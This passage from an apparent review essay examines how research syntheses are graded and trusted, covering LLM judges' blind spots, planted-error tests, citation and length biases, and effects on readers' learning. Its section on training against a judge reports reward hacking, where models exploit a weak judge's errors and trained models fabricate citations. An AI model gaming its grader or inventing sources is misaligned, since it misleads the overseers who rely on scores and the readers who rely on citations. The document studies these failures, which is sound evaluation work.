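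A review written by a person would be the most useful addition to this comparison. The reviewers scored three syntheses by models and none by a person, so we can't tell whether the low marks for insight reflect the models or the reviewers' strictness. Anderson-Frey gave the tools between 2.3 and 2.5, but nobody knows how she would have scored Schultz's review with his name removed.

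## How far the graders can be trusted

Schultz and Anderson-Frey closely read three syntheses in a field they both know and still disagreed about them. Most published scores come from graders with less basis for their judgments. Some are people working quickly, and many are LLM judges, language models used to grade other models' output. LLM judges make large tests practical, because a specialist can need hours to check one difficult claim and a report may contain hundreds. In 2026, several teams tested the graders by planting errors for them to find or by comparing their verdicts with experts' verdicts.

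### Three ways to grade a report

A grader can say which of two reports is better or give each a mark out of ten. Overall judgments like these reward whatever impresses the grader in the time available. That may include insight, which is hard to specify in a list of requirements, but also length and polish.

LLM judges are poor at giving a report a single mark. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) found that such marks agreed with human judgements less than 60% of the time. Judges that had formed a good overall impression of a report rarely checked it for errors. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that judges picked the better of two reports about 25 percentage points more often when they saw both together than when they scored each alone. Judges scoring one report at a time gave so many reports 80 or 85 that good and bad ones often tied, and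 a tie counted as a mistake.

A rubric lists what a good report should contain. In *DRACO* (2026), a test from the search company Perplexity, each task has about 39 criteria, roughly half of them on factual accuracy. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults:

score = total weight of the criteria that apply / total of the positive weights

If a rubric's positive weights add up to 100, a report that earns 60 points but contains a fault weighted −25 scores 35%. Graders using a rubric give credit for mentioning what its writers expected, so an important finding they did not expect earns nothing.

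Rubrics also specify what matters, and graders without one may use different criteria. Shudong Liu and colleagues analysed 52 mistaken verdicts and found that 33 came from judges valuing something that wasn't in the rubric. The judges hadn't seen the rubric, so some of these verdicts are differences of opinion rather than mistakes.

A claim-by-claim check looks for evidence for each statement, either in the cited sources, as DeepTRACE does, or in the wider literature. This rewards narrow, safe statements and can't catch omissions, such as the five district studies missing from the imaginary report on school hours. A rubric could catch that omission by requiring those studies, but only if the person who wrote it knew about them.

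### Experts miss planted errors

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well PhD-level specialists check claims. The specialists proposed research questions in areas where they had published, and deep research models answered them. Each specialist then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The researchers hid some claims with known answers among the ones to check. Most were real sentences that the researchers had changed to contain a realistic error, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause or a missing qualifier. The others were narrow statements that they had confirmed against the cited source.

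The specialists knew that the batch contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They correctly judged 87 of the 143 test claims (60.8%). Of those claims, 120 contained a planted error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists didn't know that proportion, and in ordinary use far fewer claims are false. Even so, they caught at most 87 of the 120 errors (73%), and only 64 (53%) if they accepted every sound claim.

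These labels would normally become the answer key for testing automatic checkers. Huang and colleagues instead let the checkers challenge the key, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score:

1. An agent checks the same claims.
2. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits a verdict with evidence.
3. The specialist compares this with the existing reasons and accepts it if it is stronger.
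4. The researchers update the key, and only then score the agent.

They ran three rounds, each with a more capable agent. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The three audits together took about a third of the specialists' total time, because each round left fewer disputes to settle.

The specialists did not simply defer to the agent. In a breakdown that matches the first audit, they were initially wrong on 56 hidden claims. The agent was right about 40 of these, and they accepted its answer on 32. On another 23 claims, only the specialist was right, and the agent persuaded them to abandon the correct answer on four. Some of the improvement may come from looking at the same claims again, but this pattern suggests most of it came from the agent's evidence.

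Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, then scored 83.4% on the revised key, compared with 53 to 59% for older tools that match claims to search snippets. But DeepFact-Eval had an advantage, because versions of it were the challengers in the second and third audits and so influenced the key it was scored against. Huang and colleagues recognise that audits can tune a key to the challenger's tendencies, and they plan to have experts re-audit it periodically.

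### Whether judges notice planted faults

Leyao Wang, Yanan He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, ran a similar test on LLM judges. They had a language model introduce one fault, such as omitted evidence or a drift off topic, in one place in a research report and leave the rest unchanged. They did the same with logs of agents' reasoning and searches. Two people checked that each fault was present in the altered version and absent from the original. The judge scored the two versions separately and passed if it gave the original a higher score.

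The best judge for reports, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed the test on 47.5% of the 200 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed on 35.0%. For the logs, the best results were 45.7% for reasoning faults and 54.5% for tool-use faults.

These figures are worse than a coin toss would give, probably because judges overlook faults and not because they prefer faulty reports. A judge also fails if it gives both versions the same score, as it probably will if it doesn't notice the fault. One model, Qwen3-32B, passed on none of the 140 pairs with faults in reasoning, which is hard to explain unless it nearly always gave equal scores.

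How the judge works makes a large difference. The table shows the share of report pairs on which each judge passed, by whether it read the whole report or one passage at a time and whether it had a rubric.

| Judge | Whole report | Whole report with rubric | Passage | Passage with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 34.8% | 55.3% |
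| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 23.2% | 56.9% |

Gemini's result more than quadrupled without any change to the model. Reading one passage at a time puts the altered text right in front of the judge, but it makes some faults harder to see, such as a report that gradually drifts away from the question. In ordinary use, nobody knows where the faults are, so the judge would have to check every passage, which would cost more and create more chances for false alarms.

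Developers also use judges to choose the best of several drafts. When the judges had to pick the original from a group with four to seven faulty versions, their accuracy fell further, especially on the logs.

### Ranking systems is easier than grading reports

Even a grader that overlooks many faults could rank systems correctly if its errors average out over many reports. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested this on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of computer science questions. The ScholarQA-CS2 score averages four measures: how many expected points a report covers, how much of the report is relevant, and two measures of the report's citations. Five experts read reports from six systems, three at a time, and gave them gold, silver and bronze medals.

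The benchmark's ranking of the six systems had a Kendall's tau (τ) correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ranking. If there are no ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of pairs in the same order, so 0.40 corresponds to 70%. For individual reports, the correlation was 0.25, or about 63%. A benchmark like this is therefore a better guide to which system to use than to whether a particular report is good.

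Even the ranking is somewhat uncertain, because leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.70. Hwang and colleagues suspect that they hurt Elicit's reports by putting all the systems' reports into the same format.

Two experts gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs, and the benchmark agreed with an expert on 52%. Both figures are low partly because a pair counts as a disagreement if only one side calls it a tie. The researchers say that half credit for such cases would raise the experts' agreement to 82.9%. It would raise agreement somewhat, but that figure can't be right, since even half credit for every disagreement would give at most 77.5%. Agreement was much higher for three systems of clearly different quality, so a benchmark can look well validated because its makers chose an easy comparison.

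Hwang and colleagues also conclude that LLM judges resemble experts working near their specialty more than experts working within it. The judge agreed with the overall preferences of the near-specialty experts on 65% of 60 pairs, and with those of the within-specialty experts on 57% of 75 pairs. With so few pairs, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The within-specialty experts also judged different questions, which they had written themselves. The conclusion is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak.

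### When graders agree and are wrong

In *OpenBioRQ*, a test made up of biomedical questions that nobody has yet answered, Jeong (2026) made judges agree much more by fixing the criteria in advance. When judges instead scored the answers on a few general qualities, their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean they put the answers in the same order.

Jeong then had a model write five to eight criteria for each question and froze them before any grading. One question asks whether therapies aimed at the glymphatic system, which clears waste from the brain, can prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer has to name a specific mechanism such a therapy could target, acknowledge that no such therapy has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid presenting any as proven. With checklists like this, the correlation rose to 0.82.

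Both figures compare language models with each other, and Jeong has left the comparison with human experts for later. A fixed checklist makes scores repeatable, but if one of its criteria is wrong, every judge will make the same mistake. There is some reason to worry about this, because the model that wrote the checklists had model-written answers as background, and model judges rated about 74% of the citations in those answers as not supporting their claims.

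Graders can agree and still be wrong because they may share errors, which is also why asking a second model adds little. Shared errors are the hardest to find. In the first DeepFact audit, the specialist and the agent were both wrong about 16 hidden claims, and all 16 labels stayed wrong. Huang and colleagues also tested their checker on an older set of scientific claims, and its estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after they reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the labels. Many of those labels may well have been wrong, but a review limited to disagreements can only raise the score, because it misses cases where the checker and the label are both wrong. The agreement figures for DeepTRACE and SmoothScore have a similar limit, since they compare a judge with only one or two people.

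Graders can disagree without either being wrong. One of Hwang and colleagues' experts cared most about relevance and coverage, while another gave far more weight to citations. Both can be good judges of what they need from a report. Agreement with the intended readers is a sensible test of how well graders judge usefulness, but for facts it is better to test them on claims already known to be true or false.

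### What sways a judge

Some grading errors are predictable. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of short answers, one right and one wrong, and made the wrong one look better. For example, they added invented references, such as a study by a "Dr. Smith at MIT", or phrases like "It is definitively established that". The table shows how often each judge still chose the right answer.

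| Advantage given to the wrong answer | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented references | 79% | 71% | 51% |
| Invented references, with a warning to the judge | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| Greater length | 94% | 95% | 76% |
| Professional formatting | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| Assertive wording | 99% | 92% | 93% |

Invented references misled the judges most. Lack of knowledge can't explain much of this, because the questions about references came from the same source as those about assertive wording, and Claude got almost all of the assertive-wording questions right. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) suggests that models may defer to citations because they learned from text in which people use citations as a shortcut to the truth.

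Warning the judge about references helped more than asking it to criticise its own verdict afterwards. In these self-criticisms, Claude often recognised that a reference was fake and the claim false, but still called its verdict unbiased. The test can't show whether the warning makes the judge too suspicious of references, because only the wrong answers had them. A judge that always chose the answer without references would have scored 100%, but would be useless for grading cited reports.

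The evidence from long reports is more reassuring. *DEER* (2025) found little association between length and the judge's scores across 800 reports. When Shudong Liu and colleagues removed all web addresses from their reports, the judges' accuracy hardly changed. But this doesn't rule out a preference for reports that appear well sourced, because they removed the addresses from both reports in each pair and left named studies in the text. They also describe judges as "intimidated" by dense tables and numbers, but the categories covering overlooked sourcing errors and surface appearance each contain only about four of the 52 mistakes they analysed.

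A judge's written reasons may not reveal its biases. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), moving the label "expert" from one answer to the other changed GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer by up to 18 percentage points. The judges' explanations almost never mentioned where an answer came from. GPT-4o is an old model, but the result is a good reason to test judges by changing one feature at a time instead of reading their explanations.

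### What happens when models train against a judge

Developers also use judges in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more common. This can magnify the effect of a small bias in the judge. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for each sound finding and, unintentionally, 0.2 points for each impressive reference. If a model can add ten references as easily as it can establish one finding, the references add 2 points and the finding adds 1. Training will then favour adding references, whether or not they support anything.

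Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small open model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers against rubrics. Three more capable models, not used in training, graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

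With the weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Among the medical criteria that this judge newly counted as met, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, only implied the required point, or only mentioned the right topic. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the model kept improving on HealthBench, a separate medical test.

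Using a strong judge solved only part of the problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without a rubric preferred those of the original model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubric criteria covered whether an answer contained something, so adding material tended to raise the score. The fault was therefore partly in the criteria, and a better judge will not correct it, because it will only apply the same criteria more faithfully.

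Two other experiments had similar results. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised coverage by five points, but the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The drop appeared only on criteria kept out of training. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), scores from a stronger judge rose and then fell, while the training judge's scores kept rising. A constant bias would have kept the gap between the two scores the same, so the model must have been learning to exploit the training judge's errors. Developers can detect this by keeping a second judge out of training, at least if it doesn't share the first one's errors.

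Training may also encourage invented citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared open models at different stages of training, all answering without search. Models that had only learned to predict text fabricated 4.8% of their citations, while models further trained to follow instructions and please users fabricated 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the further-trained models. Naboulsi also built a simple grader that used only surface features of the citations, not whether the sources existed. It rated the further-trained models' output higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

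This shows that a careless grader would reward fabrication, but not that such a grader caused the fabrication. A model that has learned to follow instructions may invent sources simply because someone asked for them. Naboulsi points out that separating the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

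## What makes readers believe a synthesis

Invented references and extra length can sway people as well as language models that grade reports. A reader who doesn't open the sources has to judge a report's accuracy by features on the page, such as its citations, length and tone. These features help only if they are more common in accurate reports than in inaccurate ones, but in several experiments they raised trust whether or not the text deserved it.

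### References that nobody checks

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment from spring 2024 in which 4,927 American adults saw answers from Google's AI search to nine queries, on subjects such as gun control and vaccines for adults. Everyone read the same text, but Li and Aral randomly assigned how it was presented. Some people saw the plain text, for example, while others saw it with clickable references. Participants rated on seven-point scales how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into a trust score.

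References raised the trust score by 0.09 points, a small effect. For seven of the answers, Li and Aral also made a second version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in that version was only 0.02 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study concludes that references create trust even when they are invalid. That seems right, but readers may still trust an answer less once they see that a link is bad. People who saw references made only about one extra click for every three answers, so most of them probably never opened the bad link. The margin of error also allows for invalid references reducing trust by about 0.05 points, half of what references add.

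The answer about inflation is more worrying because Google's original text was wrong. It listed higher government spending and tax cuts as ways to fight inflation, although these are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about how governments fight deflation. References still significantly raised trust in the answer.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, perhaps because of what they found, but people who already distrust an answer may also be more likely to check its citations.

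Much larger numbers come from Search Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models with web search, and vote for one. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed more than 12,000 votes from March to May 2025 with a standard formula for paired comparisons:

chance that answer A wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(s + βd))

Here, s is the difference in general strength between the two models, d is the standardised difference in some feature of their answers, and β is how much that feature matters. β was 0.21 for the number of citations. If the models are equally strong and d is in standard deviations, an answer with one standard deviation more citations wins 55% of the time.

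For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims. Supporting citations (β = 0.29) and irrelevant ones (β = 0.27) both raised an answer's chances of being preferred to about 57%. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users don't distinguish between them.

This conclusion is plausible but a little too firm. The data are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may appeal to users for some other reason. Some of the "irrelevant" pages covered a related subject or fell only slightly short of supporting the claim, so users might still find them useful. Users did seem to care about some differences between sources. One person who asked about sports news chose an answer that cited a news outlet's sports section, which was more up to date, over one that cited Wikipedia.

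### Length and polish

Length affected users' votes on Search Arena even more than citations did. Its β was 0.33, so an answer one standard deviation longer wins 58% of the time. The effect was less than half as large for simple factual questions, so users don't want length for its own sake. But votes don't measure whether the longer answers were more accurate.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked three models quiz questions and showed people the answers with the models' explanations. The people then estimated the probability that each answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, they were more confident in the right one about 59 to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the models' internal confidence gave 75 to 78%. The internal confidence therefore contained useful information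 about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For one model, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. The shortest version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at spotting the right ones. The chance that they were more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with no explanation.

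People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions, though the choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right. People who expected the accuracy they knew from everyday use would therefore look overconfident. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. The models are old and a quiz answer is much simpler than a report, but a report has even more text that can reassure readers without helping them judge it.

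Even specialists can mistake a model's polished writing for the work of a knowledgeable researcher. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts of machine learning papers to 69 readers with expertise in the field. Each abstract was either the human-written original, the original edited by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model), or a new version that the model wrote from the full paper. Half of the readers guessed which version they were reading, and they were right 35 times out of 98, about as often as by chance. They recognised only 3 of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model. One reader attributed such an abstract to "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding of the problem".

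When readers saw all three versions together, 45% chose the human draft edited by a model. This preference came from the readers who knew who had written what, 55% of whom chose the edited version. The others had no significant preference, so the edited text itself was probably not much better. Readers may simply like the idea of a model polishing a human draft. They chose the version they had just examined in detail only 22% of the time, and Akpinar and colleagues suspect that close scrutiny counted against it.

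They also report that readers trusted abstracts more when they knew how far a model had been involved, even if the model had written the whole text. The averages, on a scale from −2 to 2, don't support the last part:

| Version | Trust when authorship was hidden | Trust when authorship was disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Edited by the model | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by the model | 0.51 | 0.54 |

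Disclosing authorship made almost no difference to the model's own abstracts. Their two averages, 0.51 and 0.54, are practically the same, although only the one with authorship disclosed is significantly above zero. The study didn't compare the versions' accuracy, so it can't show whether readers trusted the better ones more.

Other experiments found different effects of an AI label. When Li and Aral presented the same text as an ordinary search result rather than as AI-written, people were clearly more willing to share it, but their trust was only 0.04 points higher, and that difference disappeared in a stricter statistical test. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, people accepted answers more often when they were labeled as ChatGPT's, especially for simple arithmetic. The label's effect probably depends on what people think AI is good at.

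### How true sentences can mislead

A synthesis can also change readers' opinions through what it includes and emphasises. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read about two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and a 1968 student campaign that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Each person read either shortened Wikipedia articles or factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o.

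GPT-4o wrote three versions. For the default, the researchers asked it to write as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they first gave it survey questions with answers typical of liberals or conservatives (described in the companion paper, *Generating the Past*, by Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025). Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored those opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

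| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 |

Readers' opinions differed by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale between the liberal and conservative versions. The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by similar amounts. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservative readers.

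The result for the default summary matters most for ordinary use, because nobody had asked for a slant, but it is the least certain. The difference was barely statistically significant overall and not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. Karell and colleagues say they don't consider Wikipedia or any other source unbiased, so the comparison shows only that two accurate accounts left readers with slightly different opinions, not that GPT-4o was the biased source.

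In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the study, Karell calls the effects modest but says they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiment can't test this, because it measured opinions only once, right after reading. The effects of many slanted summaries could instead fade or partly cancel out.

Readers would struggle to detect this kind of influence by checking facts. All versions contained the facts needed to answer the researchers' knowledge questions. Readers of the slanted versions answered more of these questions correctly than readers of Wikipedia did, but still came away with different opinions.

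Selection alone can have a large effect, as an imaginary set of findings on school hours shows. Suppose there are eight true findings. Four of them each double the odds that later starts raise marks, and the other four each halve those odds. A reader who starts at even odds and learns all eight ends up where they started:

1 × 2⁴ × (1/2)⁴ = 1

If a report includes only the four favourable findings, a reader who takes them for a fair sample will reach odds of 2⁴ = 16 to 1, or 94% confidence. Every sentence would pass a citation check, and the report could state each finding in a neutral tone. That tone misleads readers further if they take it as a sign that the writer has no standpoint, which Messeri and Crockett call the illusion of objectivity.

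Shu and colleagues' experiment doesn't isolate the effect of which facts are selected, because their summaries could also differ in wording and emphasis. Researchers could isolate it by writing one list of true, neutrally worded sentences and giving different readers different halves.

### When trusting fluent text is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and judging a text partly by how well it is written can be sensible. Among human writers, someone who doesn't understand a subject often struggles to explain it clearly. The value of fluency as evidence depends on how much more common it is in accurate texts:

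odds after reading = odds before × (share of accurate texts that are fluent / share of inaccurate texts that are fluent)

If 80% of accurate human reports were fluent and 40% of inaccurate ones were, fluency would double the odds that a report is accurate. If a model writes fluently 98% of the time whether it is right or wrong, its fluency is no evidence of accuracy. If 90% of that model's reports are accurate, its record still makes it reasonable to trust them, but readers can't use fluency to identify the inaccurate ones.

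There is some evidence that readers notice quality. In two experiments on health information, *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* found that people trusted accurate text more than inaccurate text. The difference was smaller among people who depended more on AI, which is a bad sign because they presumably read the most AI text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people use inconsistencies within an explanation to recognise an unreliable answer. On Search Arena, reasoning models won most often although they cited fewer sources than comparable models, apparently because they filtered out irrelevant pages. This suggests that users don't simply choose the answer with the most links.

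As models improve, the warning signs that are easiest to notice will probably disappear first. A model that no longer contradicts itself may still overstate its conclusions. Raters who judged faithfulness separately found some recent models' summaries more coherent but less faithful than human ones. An ordinary reader has no reason to make that separate judgment.

### Which displays help

The aim of a good display is to raise trust in right answers and lower it in wrong ones. Researchers often measure the gap between confidence and accuracy. They sort answers into groups by how confident people were, and then calculate:

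calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

Calibration error alone doesn't measure whether readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. If a model is right 60% of the time, a reader who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right has zero calibration error. A warning that makes people equally suspicious of every answer can therefore improve calibration without helping them choose what to check.

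Steyvers and colleagues found that stating uncertainty can bring people's confidence closer to the models' accuracy and help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They simulated a system that says "I am not sure" when the model's internal confidence is low, "I am somewhat sure" when it is moderate and "I am sure" when it is high. They did this by keeping only the ratings from their second experiment in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence.

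Yet the participants' own answers were no more accurate. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and they weren't supposed to look anything up. Readers of a cited report can open the sources, so the same warning might be more useful to them. But the experiment didn't test long reports, where the model would need a reliable confidence level for each of many conclusions.

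Coloured highlighting has weaker support. Li and Aral marked claims green if they found a valid reference and orange if they found conflicting evidence online. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. They say this held whether the model's confidence was high or low, but they never tested green alone. Highlighted answers had either both colours or only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower with only orange. If each version appeared on about half the answers, orange alone lowered trust by about a third of a point, and the two colours together hardly changed it.

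Some loss of trust is the right response to a claim with conflicting evidence. But people rated whole answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they doubted the claims highlighted in orange more than the rest. In the health experiments, highlighting had no significant effect on trust.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* makes the strongest case for showing sources. In its experiments, sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though it adds that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help. Li and Aral, however, found that references raised trust even in a wrong answer. Both results could hold if sources help people who use them but only reassure people who don't.

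Quoting the supporting passage next to each claim should make sources easier to use, because many cited pages are on the right topic but lack the specific fact they are cited for. Readers seem to want similar help. In *How Source Attribution Visualization Shapes User Attention and Preference*, an eye-tracking study of four chatbot layouts, 12 of 23 participants wanted to see who published a linked source before clicking, and 10 wanted a source panel to show which claim each source supported. Some said that when sources weren't matched to claims, they suspected the chatbot had made the sentence up. But the study measured attention and preference, so it doesn't show that quoted passages help people catch errors. Quoted passages also wouldn't reveal a one-sided selection, since every quotation in a one-sided report can be genuine.

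Showing disagreement would address that problem directly, but it may reduce trust. *Conflictive Uncertainty*, a study that didn't involve AI, compared conflicting information about a medicine with ambiguous information. On a scale from 0 to 100, conflict lowered the credibility of the sources from 49 to 38, and from 62 to 51 when the sources were doctors. If conflict also makes users trust the report less, a developer who trains a system on their votes may have a reason to hide disputes.

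Readers may have good reason to give the lower ratings, because two sources that contradict each other can't both be right. A synthesis should make readers less sure only when the evidence warrants it. Researchers could test whether it does by adding the dissenting evidence to reports on open and settled questions. If showing this evidence works, readers' confidence should fall on the open questions and stay high on the settled ones.

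## What readers learn from a synthesis

Readers may match their confidence to the evidence and still not understand the subject. For example, someone can be suitably unsure whether later school starts raise marks without knowing why they might. To find out what readers have learned, researchers have to ask them to use it, and most have asked them to write. The main experiments compare a chatbot with a search engine, or one kind of AI help with another, but none compares a model's synthesis with an expert's.

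### Advice after a summary or a search

Melumad and Yun (2025) ran the largest set of experiments, seven with 10,462 participants in all, in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*. They expected people to learn less deeply from a model's summary than from web links, even when both contain the same facts, because people who use links have to find and combine the sources themselves.

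*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes four of the experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden, read about it through either Google or ChatGPT, and then wrote advice for the friend. The task is close to how people use these tools, but the two groups may have found different facts.

The second experiment removed that difference. Its 1,979 participants each typed one query, and all received the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third kept the platform the same by comparing ordinary Google search with Google's AI Overview, on the subject of healthier living. In the fourth, other people rated the advice from the third.

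People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought and time into the advice they gave and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, less original and more like other people's, and recipients were less likely to follow it.

Adding links to the summaries did not change this pattern. In an experiment with about 800 people and a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, only about one in four participants clicked any of the links, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. The experiment therefore tested the effect of offering sources more than the effect of reading them. Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who commented on the work, thinks following the links would bring some of the benefits of a web search.

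The consistent direction of these results is good evidence that the effect exists, but weaker evidence that it is large, because samples of this size can detect very small differences. An experiment with 1,979 people split evenly into two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. With a true difference of that size, a randomly chosen searcher would do better than a randomly chosen summary reader about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

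### How well advice measures understanding

People who write advice need some of the abilities that Hills includes in understanding, such as choosing what matters and putting it into words for someone else. But Melumad and Yun's measures of the advice also depend on things that have little to do with understanding.

The length of participants' advice depends partly on effort. Hedrih points out that their pay did not depend on its quality, so someone who understood the summary might write only three lines. Paying people for correct answers to specific questions would help separate what they know from what they bother to write.

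Recipients may have found the searchers' advice more persuasive partly because it was longer. People tend to trust longer texts, as they did in Steyvers and colleagues' quiz experiment. Original or persuasive advice can also be wrong. Advice to plant tomatoes outdoors a month before the last frost would be unusual, but following it would kill the plants.

Similarity in the advice is also hard to interpret. In the second experiment, everyone in the summary group read the same text, while searchers could open different links. This would probably make the summary readers' advice more alike even if both groups understood what they read equally well.

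A group can still know less when its members read similar things. Suppose there are 20 useful facts about growing vegetables, and each of ten people remembers five. If they remember five at random, the chance that all ten miss a particular fact is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, so the group will know about 19 of the 20 facts. If they all remember the same five, the group knows only those five, and its members have much less to learn from each other, even though each person knows as many facts as before.

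People who read summaries said they had learned less, so they seem to have noticed that something was missing. This finding runs against the warning that AI gives people an illusion of understanding. The readers may have inferred that they had learned little because they had made little effort. That inference would be sensible here, but it could mislead people when a clear explanation saves them work.

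### No clear difference on debated topics

In *Search or Chat?*, Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026) measured learning more directly. They randomly assigned each of 194 people a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, and one of four topics, such as whether to ban bottled water or whether pupils should wear uniforms. Before and after using the tool, participants listed arguments for and against and briefly explained their own opinion.

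The researchers counted the arguments that appeared only in the second list. They also scored the final explanation from 0 to 4, with up to two points each for coherence and for the perspectives it mentioned.

| Average | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| New arguments listed | 2.58 | 2.77 |
| Reasoning score (0–4) | 2.85 | 2.82 |
| Self-rated learning (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.85 |
| Time with the tool | 329 seconds | 479 seconds |

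The groups hardly differed on either measure of learning. The chatbot group scored about 0.08 standard deviations higher on new arguments, and the search group about 0.04 higher on reasoning. But 194 people are too few to rule out a small effect. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for reasoning runs from 0.28 points worse with the chatbot to 0.22 points better. A loss of 0.28 points would be about 0.3 standard deviations, and Melumad and Yun's larger experiments could detect effects smaller than that.

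The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes their result. It does make a large loss on these tasks unlikely, and it found no sign that chatbot users thought they had learned less.

Differences in time spent learning may help explain why the two studies disagree. Melumad and Yun's summary readers spent less time than the searchers, while Yu and colleagues' chatbot users spent 46% more. Yu and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have been more engaging or its replies may have taken longer to read. If people learn less from summaries mainly because they stop sooner, people who keep reading may lose little. But chatbot users listed fewer new arguments per minute (0.35, compared with 0.47), so the longer reading was not very productive. An experiment that fixes the time for half of its participants could test this explanation.

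The count of new arguments is a weak measure of learning, though. The researchers planned to compare the number of arguments people gave before and after using a tool, but most participants didn't repeat their first answers, so the researchers counted new arguments instead. People who have just listed three arguments about school uniforms can often think of two more without reading anything. Both groups used a tool, so we can't tell how many of the new arguments came from the search engine or the chatbot. If most came from what people already knew, the two groups would have similar counts even if one tool taught much more.

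Yu and colleagues acknowledge that familiar topics make this problem worse. Most adults have heard the arguments about social media, and 87% of these participants had at least a bachelor's degree. Participants who started with strong opinions gave fewer new arguments and reasoned less well, whichever tool they used. The researchers suggest that what people already know and believe about such a topic may matter more than the tool.

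### Assistants that make people do some of the work

In an interview for Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?*, Melumad worries that people passively accept ready-made answers, but does not blame the technology itself. If passivity is the problem, an assistant that requires more of its users should teach them more, and one small experiment suggests that it does.

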